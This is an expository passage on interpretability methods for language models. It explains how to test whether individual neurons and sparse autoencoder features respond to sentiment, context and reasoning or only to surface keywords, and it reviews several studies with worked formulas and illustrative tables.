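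A simpler approach is to insert each candidate word into a few fixed templates and measure the activation. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature whose available example texts did not include the token "endforeach", which closes a loop in some programming languages. In a test with six templates, this token activated the feature most in five and second most in the other. For a sentiment neuron, such a test would measure rare words like "execrable" in the same contexts as common ones, though only in those the templates provide.

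### The small share carried by the strongest activations

A neuron also affects the model when its activation is moderate. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier, comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss (how far its predictions are from the correct answers) on each image. They divided each change by its total over all images, then averaged the two results to get the neuron's impact I(x) on image x.

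With the images ranked by activation, the share of the impact carried by the top fraction β is

top impact(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, this would be equal to β. These are the averages over all the neurons:

| Images included | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% |
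| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, but they are so few that more than 98% of the impact comes from other images. Many methods for describing neurons use only the top 15 to 100 examples.

Images that activate a neuron less strongly may also have a different subject. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Another neuron responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so a description based on its top examples is correct but too narrow.

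To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron like 136, the predicted activation would be

w₁ × P(snow in the image) + w₂ × P(dog in the image)

where other models estimate the probabilities and the method chooses up to ten concepts and their weights. For neurons in ResNet-50's last group of layers, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice that of the best earlier method. But on a version of Bills and colleagues' replacement test, the average score was only 0.07 out of 1. Most of what these neurons do remains undescribed.

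The exact percentages may not hold for language models. If a neuron is exactly zero on most tokens, as OPT's token detectors are, setting it to zero affects only the few tokens on which it is active. But many small activations can outweigh a few large ones. If a neuron has an activation of 10 at 100 positions and 1 at 10,000 positions, the large activations add up to 1,000 and the small ones to 10,000.

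### Sampling several corpora and the whole range

An analyst should therefore compute average-activation lists separately on several kinds of text, and read examples from the whole range of activations. For a sentiment neuron, the texts could be film reviews, product reviews, news and fiction. The analyst can cover the range by dividing it into equal bands (Oikarinen and Weng used eight between zero and the maximum) and drawing random examples from each. The highest bands contain far fewer inputs, so the analyst should also report how many positions fall into each band.

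Two lists from different corpora may differ only by chance. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored automatic descriptions of about 250 sparse autoencoder features from each of two language models, using several corpora and several random draws of examples. They measured how consistently the same features scored well with

between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

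which is near 1 if each feature keeps its score and near 0 if the scores mostly reflect the conditions of the test. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, one common score had a value of 0.03 across corpora. Across random draws from the same corpus, it was −0.02, which means no consistency at all (estimates can fall slightly below zero).

van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and computer code because it really is specific to one of them. That explanation is much less plausible for the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. Yet the ten best-scoring features on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict.

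A word list needs the same check. Before comparing reviews with news, the analyst can split the reviews into two random halves, keeping each review whole, and make a list from each half. If "moving" averages 1.8 in one half and 0.3 in the other, its low average in the news needs no special explanation. If it averages about 1.8 in both halves, the difference between reviews and news is probably real.

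## Topic and sentiment carried over from earlier words

A neuron's average activation on a word can be the same in every sample of text even if the neuron isn't responding to that word. Both kinds of word list attribute a neuron's activation to the current token, but attention often carries a passage's topic or attitude to the neuron from earlier tokens. For example, a neuron that is active throughout articles about astronomy will have a high average on "telescope" because the word mostly occurs in such articles, even if the neuron doesn't respond to the word itself.

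An analyst can separate the current token's effect on a neuron from that of earlier words by holding the token fixed and varying the text before it. Gibson (2025) used this idea in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* to list the context words that drive neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small, almost entirely from the model's weights.

### How earlier words reach a first-layer neuron

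The first layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, each with its own attention weights and its own learned matrix for transforming the vectors it adds up. Gibson split a position's share of a head's attention into a part that depends on where it is and a part that depends on its token:

share of position i = pos_i × content(x_i) / D

x_i is the token at position i, and pos_i is the share of attention position i would get if every token were the same. The factor content(x_i) raises or lowers this share depending on the actual token. D is the sum of pos × content over all positions, which makes the shares add up to 1. The split is an approximation, but it typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

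Gibson then focused on six heads that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. For these heads, D is fairly stable because it averages over many words. If a head attended evenly to 500 words drawn at random, D would vary only 1/√500, or about 4.5%, as much as the content factor varies from word to word. Gibson therefore measured D for each head on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant.

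With D fixed, every token adds a fixed amount. Leaving out the model's rescaling of vectors, the contribution of token t to a neuron with input weights K is

c(t) = sum over the six heads h of content_h(t) × (K·W_h e_t) / D_h

where e_t is the token's embedding and W_h is the head's matrix. The earlier text then adds this much to the neuron's input:

sum over positions i of pos_i × c(x_i)

The current token also affects how a head distributes its attention, so Gibson always used "the" as the current token and placed it halfway through the longest text the model can process. Any difference in this sum between two texts must then come from the other words.

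A single earlier word usually adds little to the neuron's input. Suppose 200 earlier positions each have a weight of 0.005. A token with a contribution of 6 then adds 0.03, while 40 such tokens add 1.2. The neuron would need many related words in the passage to become active.

To find neurons that depend strongly on context, Gibson computed c(t) for the whole vocabulary and kept a neuron if its 20th largest contribution in absolute value was above 5.0. Using the 20th rather than the largest presumably keeps out neurons with only a few extreme tokens. Gibson chose the threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass.

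### Lists of context words

The tokens with the highest contributions often have an obvious theme. The table shows a selection from the lists of five neurons, with shortened versions of the labels from the language model DeepSeek R1.

| Neuron | Label | Some of the tokens with the highest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 704 | UK culture | UK, London, favour, Labour, centre, BBC, behaviour |
| 508 | Astronomy | universe, spacecraft, Jupiter, telescope, methane, asteroid |
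| 964 | Food and dining | customers, beer, menu, parking, friendly, delicious |
| 815 | Psychology | dream, mental, suffering, joy, anger, anxiety |
| 1382 | Medical symptoms | showing, famous, surprising, diseases, forgot, malaria |

Gibson describes neuron 704 more precisely as separating Commonwealth from American English. Its lowest contributions come from tokens such as "favor", "color", "defense" and "mom". The fragment "recogn" ranks near the top and "recognize" near the bottom, probably because GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling but splits "recognise". The calibration text did not activate this neuron, so the theme cannot have come from British examples in that text.

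A cosine list could miss such a neuron for the same reason it could miss the words behind RoBERTa's sentiment neuron. The list ranks tokens by how well e_t aligns with K, but earlier tokens affect the neuron through K·W_h e_t.

An average-activation list would probably reveal the topic of neuron 704, since "Labour" and "favour" mostly occur in Commonwealth texts. But it would look like a list from a keyword detector for British spellings. Gibson's method avoids this confusion because the current token is always "the".

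However, the method does not find contextual sentiment neurons. Each word in the formula adds its own amount, and word order matters only through pos_i, which changes little between neighbouring positions, so "great, not dull" and "dull, not great" would have nearly the same effect. For these six heads, the neurons behave like bag-of-words units. Gibson's instructions to DeepSeek R1 likewise describe the contributions as naive Bayes classification, a standard method that adds up a score for each word.

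Some of the lists contain emotive words without separating praise from criticism. Neuron 815's list has "joy" and "pleasure" near the top along with "anger" and "suffering", so the neuron seems to respond to discussion of feelings. Neuron 964 might be slightly more active on favourable restaurant reviews because its list includes "friendly" and "delicious", but most of its words are about eating out.

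### How accurate the context lists are

Gibson checked the formula against the model on 1,000 random web texts. At each position, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran GPT-2 and multiplied the actual output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights. The median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions was 0.95, and the median unexplained variance was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave about 10% unexplained if the estimates were on the right scale, so part of the error is probably systematic.

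One such error occurred with the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words such as "the" and "of". This changes D, so the formula consistently underestimated how strongly the text drives a neuron for religious language. Computer code also has unusual values of D. Gibson suggests calibrating on a text of the same kind as the one under study.

The test also covers only the part of the neuron's input that comes from the six heads. The current token, the other heads and the bias can still keep the neuron inactive.

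The published lists are probably tidier than a random sample, because Gibson asked DeepSeek R1 to omit offensive neurons and those with many odd fragments, and to set aside tokens that seemed out of place. Even so, some labels are doubtful. Neuron 1382 is labelled "medical symptoms", but only about five of its 33 printed tokens are medical, and the rest include "Genius", "peculiar" and "comparatively". This label would probably fail a word-intrusion test.

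The analysis also covers only the first layer, where the inputs to attention are just token and position embeddings. It would be harder to apply to models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that Llama and many other recent models use. In those models, a head may attend more to one token than another at some distances but not at others.

### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

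A first-layer tally cannot handle negation well, so a contextual sentiment neuron probably depends on several layers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues examined how sentiment changes across the layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models. They mostly studied a direction instead of single neurons.

A neuron's input weights define a direction. A model may also represent sentiment along a direction that matches no neuron's input weights but slightly affects many neurons.

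Tigges and colleagues found the direction using sentences such as "I thought this movie was great, I loved it", varying the adjective among about 30 positive and 30 negative ones. Their simplest method subtracts the model's average state at the negative adjectives from its average state at the positive ones. They tried four other methods, including a linear classifier and a search for the direction that most changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

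A direction learned from adjectives might only separate nice words from nasty ones. In GPT-2 small, a direction learned this way at the embeddings sorted adverbs by sentiment no better than chance, but one learned in layer 6 sorted 84% of them correctly. A cosine list compares a neuron's weights with the embeddings, which do not yet contain this more general representation.

The researchers also tested 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". They measured the state at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. The sentiment changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. "Doubt" started out negative and became positive within a few layers.

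A bag-of-words tally could reproduce that change if "don't" had a large positive weight. But that weight would also make "like" more positive in "I don't like you", which is also in the text Tigges and colleagues print. If the 27 examples include both kinds of negation, no fixed weight for "don't" can explain the result. This is better evidence for contextual sentiment than any of the word lists, although it comes from a small set of short sentences and is about a direction rather than a neuron.

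### Sentiment stored at commas and other neutral words

To test whether Pythia-2.8b uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it from the model's state x by replacing x with x − (x·d)d, where d is the unit vector in that direction. They selected SST film-review sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the model | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
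|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | 38 |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 18 |
| Random directions removed at every token | under 1 |
| Whole state at each comma replaced with the average comma state | 19 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 38-point loss is 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas causes nearly half of that loss. Replacing the entire state at the commas lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing the one direction there, which suggests that the commas contribute mostly sentiment to this task.

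The method used to find this direction optimises its effect on the model's answers, so it might overfit, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. But they trained the direction on the simple film sentences and tested it on SST, and random directions had almost no effect, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The model uses information stored at the commas that it does not fully recover from elsewhere in the text. In another experiment, the model read that one person loves parties and another hates them, and had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The researchers kept the model's attention fixed and replaced the information at some positions with information from a version with the opposite preferences. Replacing it only at the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 37%. Replacing it at the words before the commas reduced the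 gap by 38%, and replacing it at both reduced the gap by 75%.

The neutral positions matter more as the text gets longer. When nothing separated the statement of preference from the rest of the story, replacing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrase before it. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, the ratio was 1.15. In film sentences, GPT-2 small used the second occurrence of "movie" in a similar way.

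A list of average activations would hide this, because a neuron that is positive on commas after praise and negative on commas after criticism could average near 0 on commas. Separate averages for praise and criticism would show the difference. Storing sentiment at a few positions might also help explain why Wang and colleagues found such weak sentiment signals when they averaged a neuron's activation over all the words of a review.

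Finding sentiment stored at a comma doesn't show how the model arrived at it, though. A head could just be collecting traces of "great" and "dull" there. The negation examples are evidence against a pure tally, but Tigges and colleagues did not report whether commas after negated phrases store the reversed sentiment. The late change at the end of a sentence in OpenAI's review model leaves a similar question open.

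### Single neurons that change the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues also looked for neurons in GPT-2 small whose output weights align unusually well with the sentiment direction. Besides the neuron for "hesitate" after a negation, they describe a layer 5 neuron that activates on negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't". A layer 6 neuron responds to "but" after "not bad", and another in that layer seems to respond to phrases like "however" when they follow something negative.

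For the "hesitate" neuron, the researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and traced the difference back through the model. One head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but doesn't when it is "always". A neuron in layer 2 normally responds to "hesitate" but is inactive when the word follows "not". These and a few other components determine whether the "hesitate" neuron becomes active. The researchers call the examples anecdotal and do not report how many neurons behave like this.

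An analyst can also test a supposed sentiment neuron by comparing its input weights with the sentiment direction in the neuron's own layer, rather than with word embeddings. In GPT-2 small, a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance and clear evidence of a connection. A low cosine would not rule out a connection, because the neuron might respond to sentiment along a different direction.

### Newer studies of negation

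*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced how negation moves through the model by replacing parts of its activity on negated sentences with activity from affirmative ones. The effect was strongest around layers 4 and 5, where a few attention heads accounted for most of it. This fits the sentiment results, in which words like "doubt" changed sign after a few layers.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines whether a model processes "not Y" by suppressing its representation of Y or by constructing a new representation of the opposite. At the last token, the output of middle-layer attention promoted the word "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers conclude that the model constructs the opposite and that attention carries it to the last token.

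If the same happens with opinions, a neuron at the end of "not good" could receive something close to "bad". The neuron would then respond correctly to the negation without itself detecting "not" or "good". But the study's examples are facts, and sentiment is less clear-cut. For example, "not terrible" doesn't mean "excellent".

### Emotion representations and texts without emotive words

Most recent work on sentiment and emotion also concerns directions across many neurons. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained classifiers on different layers of Llama models and found that positive and negative sentiment was easiest to detect in the middle layers. Measuring sentiment at the last token did not consistently work best, as one would expect if models also store it at earlier positions.

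In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes these as 171 vectors that affect the model's behaviour, and notes that the "desperate" vector can be highly active while the model's output seems composed. This suggests the vector does not depend on emotive words in the output, though the prompt may still contain them. The second paper also found emotion representations in nine small models, the smallest with 124 million parameters, but the method that worked on the large model did not transfer directly.

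Emotion directions also seem to be more than lists of English words. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found them consistent across datasets and languages. Changing a model's state along these directions shifted the emotion of Hindi texts by roughly 50% on average and of German theatre texts by more than 80%.

Steering a model toward an emotion can bring out the emotion's vocabulary more than the emotion itself. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers moved a model's state along a line between joy and anger. Three people who did not know which way it had moved agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was incoherent and mostly garbled profanity. The direction may partly represent swear words, or the researchers may have pushed the state too far from its normal range.

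Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, come closer to a test without emotive words. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 everyday events, each in four tones and for four audiences, 3,536 texts in all. One negative account, written for children, describes a restaurant that moved a reservation: "they didn't tell everyone well, so people had to wait longer". It contains no word like "awful" and conveys negative sentiment by describing what happened.

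For each pair of texts, Du and colleagues subtracted the model's state on the negative version from its state on the positive one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The average difference for each type of variation (tone or audience) had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction.

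Individual pairs matched the direction much less closely than the average did. The direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference, and removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. The average matches better because it cancels what is particular to each event. As a rough estimate, if the direction accounts for 19% of every difference and the rest is unrelated across the 33 events, the average would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the direction.

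After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell which tone or audience a difference came from more often than with shuffled labels, so some of the remainder was systematic. When they steered Llama with the components for tone, blinded judges preferred the steered text as the match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons. The text kept the requested positive or negative sentiment in 98.7% of cases. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* that a straight line only approximates how models represent sentiment, although such a line transfers well to new material.

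Du and colleagues varied tone and audience but not negation, and many of their negative texts contain words like "confusing" or "delays". Their shared direction could therefore still partly reflect a tally of such words. Tone also matters for single neurons. A neuron might separate praise from criticism in casual reviews mainly because it responds to a component specific to casual language, and then do poorly on formal reviews. Testing it on matched pairs in several tones would reveal this, but a word list from casual reviews would not.

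## Adding and removing keywords: the 2026 test of reasoning features

A more direct test of whether a unit depends on certain words is to add or remove them and measure how its activation changes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* with sparse autoencoder features that seemed to mark reasoning. These features raise much the same problem as sentiment neurons. A model working through a question step by step often writes words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that is active on such text may respond to the reasoning or only to the words.

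Donnelly and Roegiest had appended "Wonderful" and "Terrible" to reviews to mislead classifiers that used thousands of units. Ma and colleagues instead measured one feature at a time and inserted the words that seemed to activate it most.

### How they chose the features and the words

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. A paraphrase that keeps the reasoning must not change the feature's activation much.

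Their examples of reasoning came from worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and from about 6,000 general questions with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

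d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / (pooled standard deviation)

The top 100 features became the candidates. The two reasoning datasets produced mostly different candidates. In Google's Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 were the same for both datasets, which already makes it doubtful that many of them respond to reasoning in general.

To choose the words, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens in the reasoning texts by each candidate feature's average activation on them, using only tokens that occurred at least five times. They made similar lists of two-token and three-token sequences. The experiment therefore also tests such lists, since inserting the top words should have little effect if the feature doesn't respond to them.

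Ma and colleagues inserted each feature's top tokens into 500 ordinary texts in eight ways. The simplest was to put three of the tokens at the start. Other methods spread the tokens through the text, replaced random words with them, or inserted whole sequences. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's d. They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, "partially" token-driven if it was from 0.5 up to 0.8, "weakly" token-driven if it was from 0.2 up to 0.5, and "context-dependent" if it was below 0.2.

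### What the inserted words did

Ma and colleagues report that inserting a few tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the configuration. These figures include weak effects and cover the 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset. Across all 22 configurations, including six with other models and two with different ways of ranking the features, the range is 43% to 96%.

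| Model | Configurations | Strong effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% |
| Gemma-3 4B, other rankings | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The word "activated" overstates the weakest effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the inserted words had a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time. For a d of 0.8, it would be 71%. Even the weak effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts in each group a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors. In the Gemma-2 models, hardly any candidates had a strong effect.

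The results for activation size are similarly mixed. In layer 22 of Gemma-3 12B, the candidates' average activation was 417 on the texts from the Pile, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning, so inserting a few words closed nearly all of the gap. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertion closed only about a third. A minority of very large activations probably dominates the averages.

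Ma and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated tokens inserted in the same way. Three stray words at the start of a passage make it odd, and some features may respond to that. In the configuration where they compared the methods, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of features. Inserting random tokens of similar frequency would show how much of this effect depends on the particular words.

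The basic result seems reproducible. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports a full rerun in which 46 features were token-driven, 12 partially, 21 weakly and 21 context-dependent. The original counts were 46, 12, 19 and 23.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

A context-dependent feature may still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, Gemini then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning without the pattern.

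A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation was above 50% of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped once there were three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then made the final judgment.

It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the additional ones to be genuine. Ma and colleagues report the number of search rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of these needed no more than two.

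Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3 4B is active on the "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation was roughly 677 whether the sentence introduced a calculation or was about wiping a table. When Gemini rewrote the calculations without that phrase, the feature stayed nearly inactive. The inserted-token test had missed this feature, perhaps because inserting three separate tokens does not reproduce the phrase.

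Other counterexamples are more doubtful. One "non-reasoning" text describes working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is a short piece of practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. In one, a passage where the model plans how to answer a question about AI ethics became a plain statement about where the ethical risks are greatest. A feature that responded to planning should be inactive on that paraphrase.

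It would also help to know that a feature can pass the test. Ma and colleagues could have included an artificial feature built to track reasoning, or a feature for a simpler concept that researchers already understand. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the candidates are all poor or the search for counterexamples is too demanding.

### Why sparse features may favour surface cues

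Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect autoencoder features to respond to cues like "wait". They write the model's state during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a direction for the cue, which is the same in every reasoning text. The vector g is random, spreads over m other directions, and represents everything that varies between texts, such as the wording and the division into steps.

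A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild h from a few active features, so its training penalises activations by their size. With penalty λ and perpendicular features, the best solution moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is one large coordinate, so most of it remains. The varying part is made up of many small coordinates, typically of size b/√m, and nearly all of these may disappear.

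Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so every coordinate loses 0.2. The formula in Ma and colleagues' proof then gives these figures:

| Part of the state | Typical size of a coordinate | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | 64% |
| Varying part, 4 directions | 0.5 | 50% |
| Varying part, 100 directions | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Varying part, 400 directions | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

They prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest coordinates.

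The argument depends on reasoning having no direction of its own. If the model used a single stable direction to represent that it is reasoning, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as the cue. Tigges and colleagues found evidence of such a direction for sentiment. The argument also concerns the penalty used to train autoencoders, so it gives no reason to expect RoBERTa's feed-forward neurons to favour keywords.

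### Features that respond to a cue and to something more

A feature can respond to both a word and reasoning. For example, a feature's activation might rise by 3 when "wait" appears and by 2 when the text contains reasoning. Inserting "wait" into ordinary text would have a large effect, so Ma and colleagues would call the feature token-driven. They would not test it further, because they looked for counterexamples only among the context-dependent features. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out such mixed features, or reasoning that the model represents across many features.

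*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) judges features from ten strongly activating examples. A feature counts as conceptual if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of the examples and no surface rule is sufficient by itself. The examples may still contain words related to the concept. Because this method relies on reading examples, it cannot establish how the feature would respond without those words.

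Steering has also not settled whether reasoning features are keyword detectors. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified features that they consider related to reasoning. Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.2% and the reasoning became 20.5% longer. They also report that these features are present only in models capable of reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature for "wait" could have similar effects, since a model that writes "wait" is likely to recheck its work.

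When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their own candidate features in Gemma-3 12B, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the first two drops are large. Amplifying a feature to twice its highest normal activation may simply disrupt the model, so these results are weak evidence of what the features represent.

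### Huang and colleagues' test of neuron explanations

The same approach works for single neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL in Bills and colleagues' study, chosen at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. If an explanation is correct, the neuron should be active on all the words and phrases that fit it, and only on those.

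Huang and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5, to list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the explanation. The neurons were inactive on 36% of the words and phrases that should have activated them, and half of the words and phrases that did activate them did not fit the explanation. Combining the two measures gives an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Explanations assigned to random neurons scored 0.

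The second error rate may slightly overstate the problem, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Still, it shows that an explanation with a high score can be wrong. Bills and colleagues' score used only ten passages for each neuron, five strongly activating and five random. Suppose an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. Testing the neuron on sentences written to include "2001" would reveal it immediately.

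Huang and colleagues found at least six errors involving opposites among the 100 explanations they checked by hand. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes", but the neuron stayed about as active when they replaced words like "negligible" and "minor" with opposites such as "drastic" and "major". A neuron with "great" and "superb" at the top of its list could likewise respond to strong opinions, whether positive or negative.

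Context caused errors too. A neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" was active on the name of a day only when it followed "on", as in "on Wednesday". It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations imply. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer "2001".

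Changing one neuron did not have the expected effect on any task tested, so the researchers also changed groups of neurons with similar explanations. On most tasks, groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations did no better than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations were high on the relevant words and low on others did much better. Activations on words can therefore identify neurons that matter, even when a written explanation does not. The evidence that changing a single neuron is not enough is so far limited to these tasks and GPT-2 XL, and Arora and colleagues have since found a neuron in Llama that can change an answer on its own.

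### A two-by-two test for sentiment

Ma and colleagues added cues to text without reasoning and removed them from text with it, but they judged the two changes by different rules. A sentiment test can put both on the same scale by combining positive words, present or absent, with a positive or negative attitude. The activations in this example are invented averages over many sentences of each kind:

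| Attitude | Positive words present | Positive words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "The acting was great." 2.1 | "We saw it again the next night." 0.4 |
| Negative | "The acting was not great." 1.9 | "We asked for a refund." 0.3 |

The keyword effect is the average change from adding positive words while the attitude stays the same:

((2.1 − 0.4) + (1.9 − 0.3)) / 2 = 1.65

The sentiment effect is the average difference between positive and negative texts with the same status for positive words:

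((2.1 − 1.9) + (0.4 − 0.3)) / 2 = 0.15

This neuron responds mostly to the keywords. If its activations had a standard deviation of 1 and the test used 50 sentences of each kind, each effect would have a standard error of about 0.14. The keyword effect would then be clearly different from zero, but the true sentiment effect could easily be zero.

Other neurons could have quite different patterns:

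| Neuron | Positive, with words | Positive, without | Negative, with words | Negative, without | Keyword effect | Sentiment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly keywords | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Mostly sentiment | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| Both, independently | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only sincere words of praise | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

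The last two neurons have the same effects but respond differently to added positive words. Adding these words raises the activation of the neuron that responds to both by 0.9 in either kind of text. It raises the activation of the neuron that responds only to sincere praise by 1.8 in positive texts and not at all in negative ones. An analyst should therefore report all four averages as well as the two effects.

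A bag-of-words unit, which only adds up word weights, can still pass this test. Suppose a unit starts at 1 and adds 1 for "great", 1 for "again", −2 for "not" and −1 for "refund". It ends at 2 on both positive sentences and at 0 on both negative ones. This gives a sentiment effect of 2 and a keyword effect of 0, which looks like perfect evidence of a contextual sentiment neuron. The share of variance explained by the current token has a different weakness, because it misses the influence of earlier words altogether.

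Even carefully written texts can contain such clues. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) has 192 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version with the same characters and setting. In one scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, but in the neutral version the fund has grown by four percent. A program that scores sentiment word by word still gave significantly different scores to the emotional and neutral scenes, partly because of words such as "death" and "wrong". The scores were a poor guide to the emotion itself, because the median pointed in the wrong direction for six of the eight emotions.

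In earlier work, Keeman found that classifiers could perfectly separate 96 such scenes from their neutral versions using the internal states of each of six models. The models can therefore distinguish them without emotion words. But the classifiers reached this accuracy in fairly early layers, so words about the situation may have been enough.

To rule out a tally, the positive and negative texts should contain exactly the same words:

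| Positive words | Positive attitude | Negative attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "I expected it to be dull, but it was great." | "I expected it to be great, but it was dull." |
| Absent | "I would skip dinner for this film." | "I would skip this film for dinner." |

An ordinary bag-of-words unit has a sentiment effect of zero on these sentences. A tally that weights recent words more heavily could still separate the sentences in the top row, because one ends in "great" and the other in "dull". The analyst can add versions with the clauses reversed, such as "It was great, though I expected it to be dull", and average the results.

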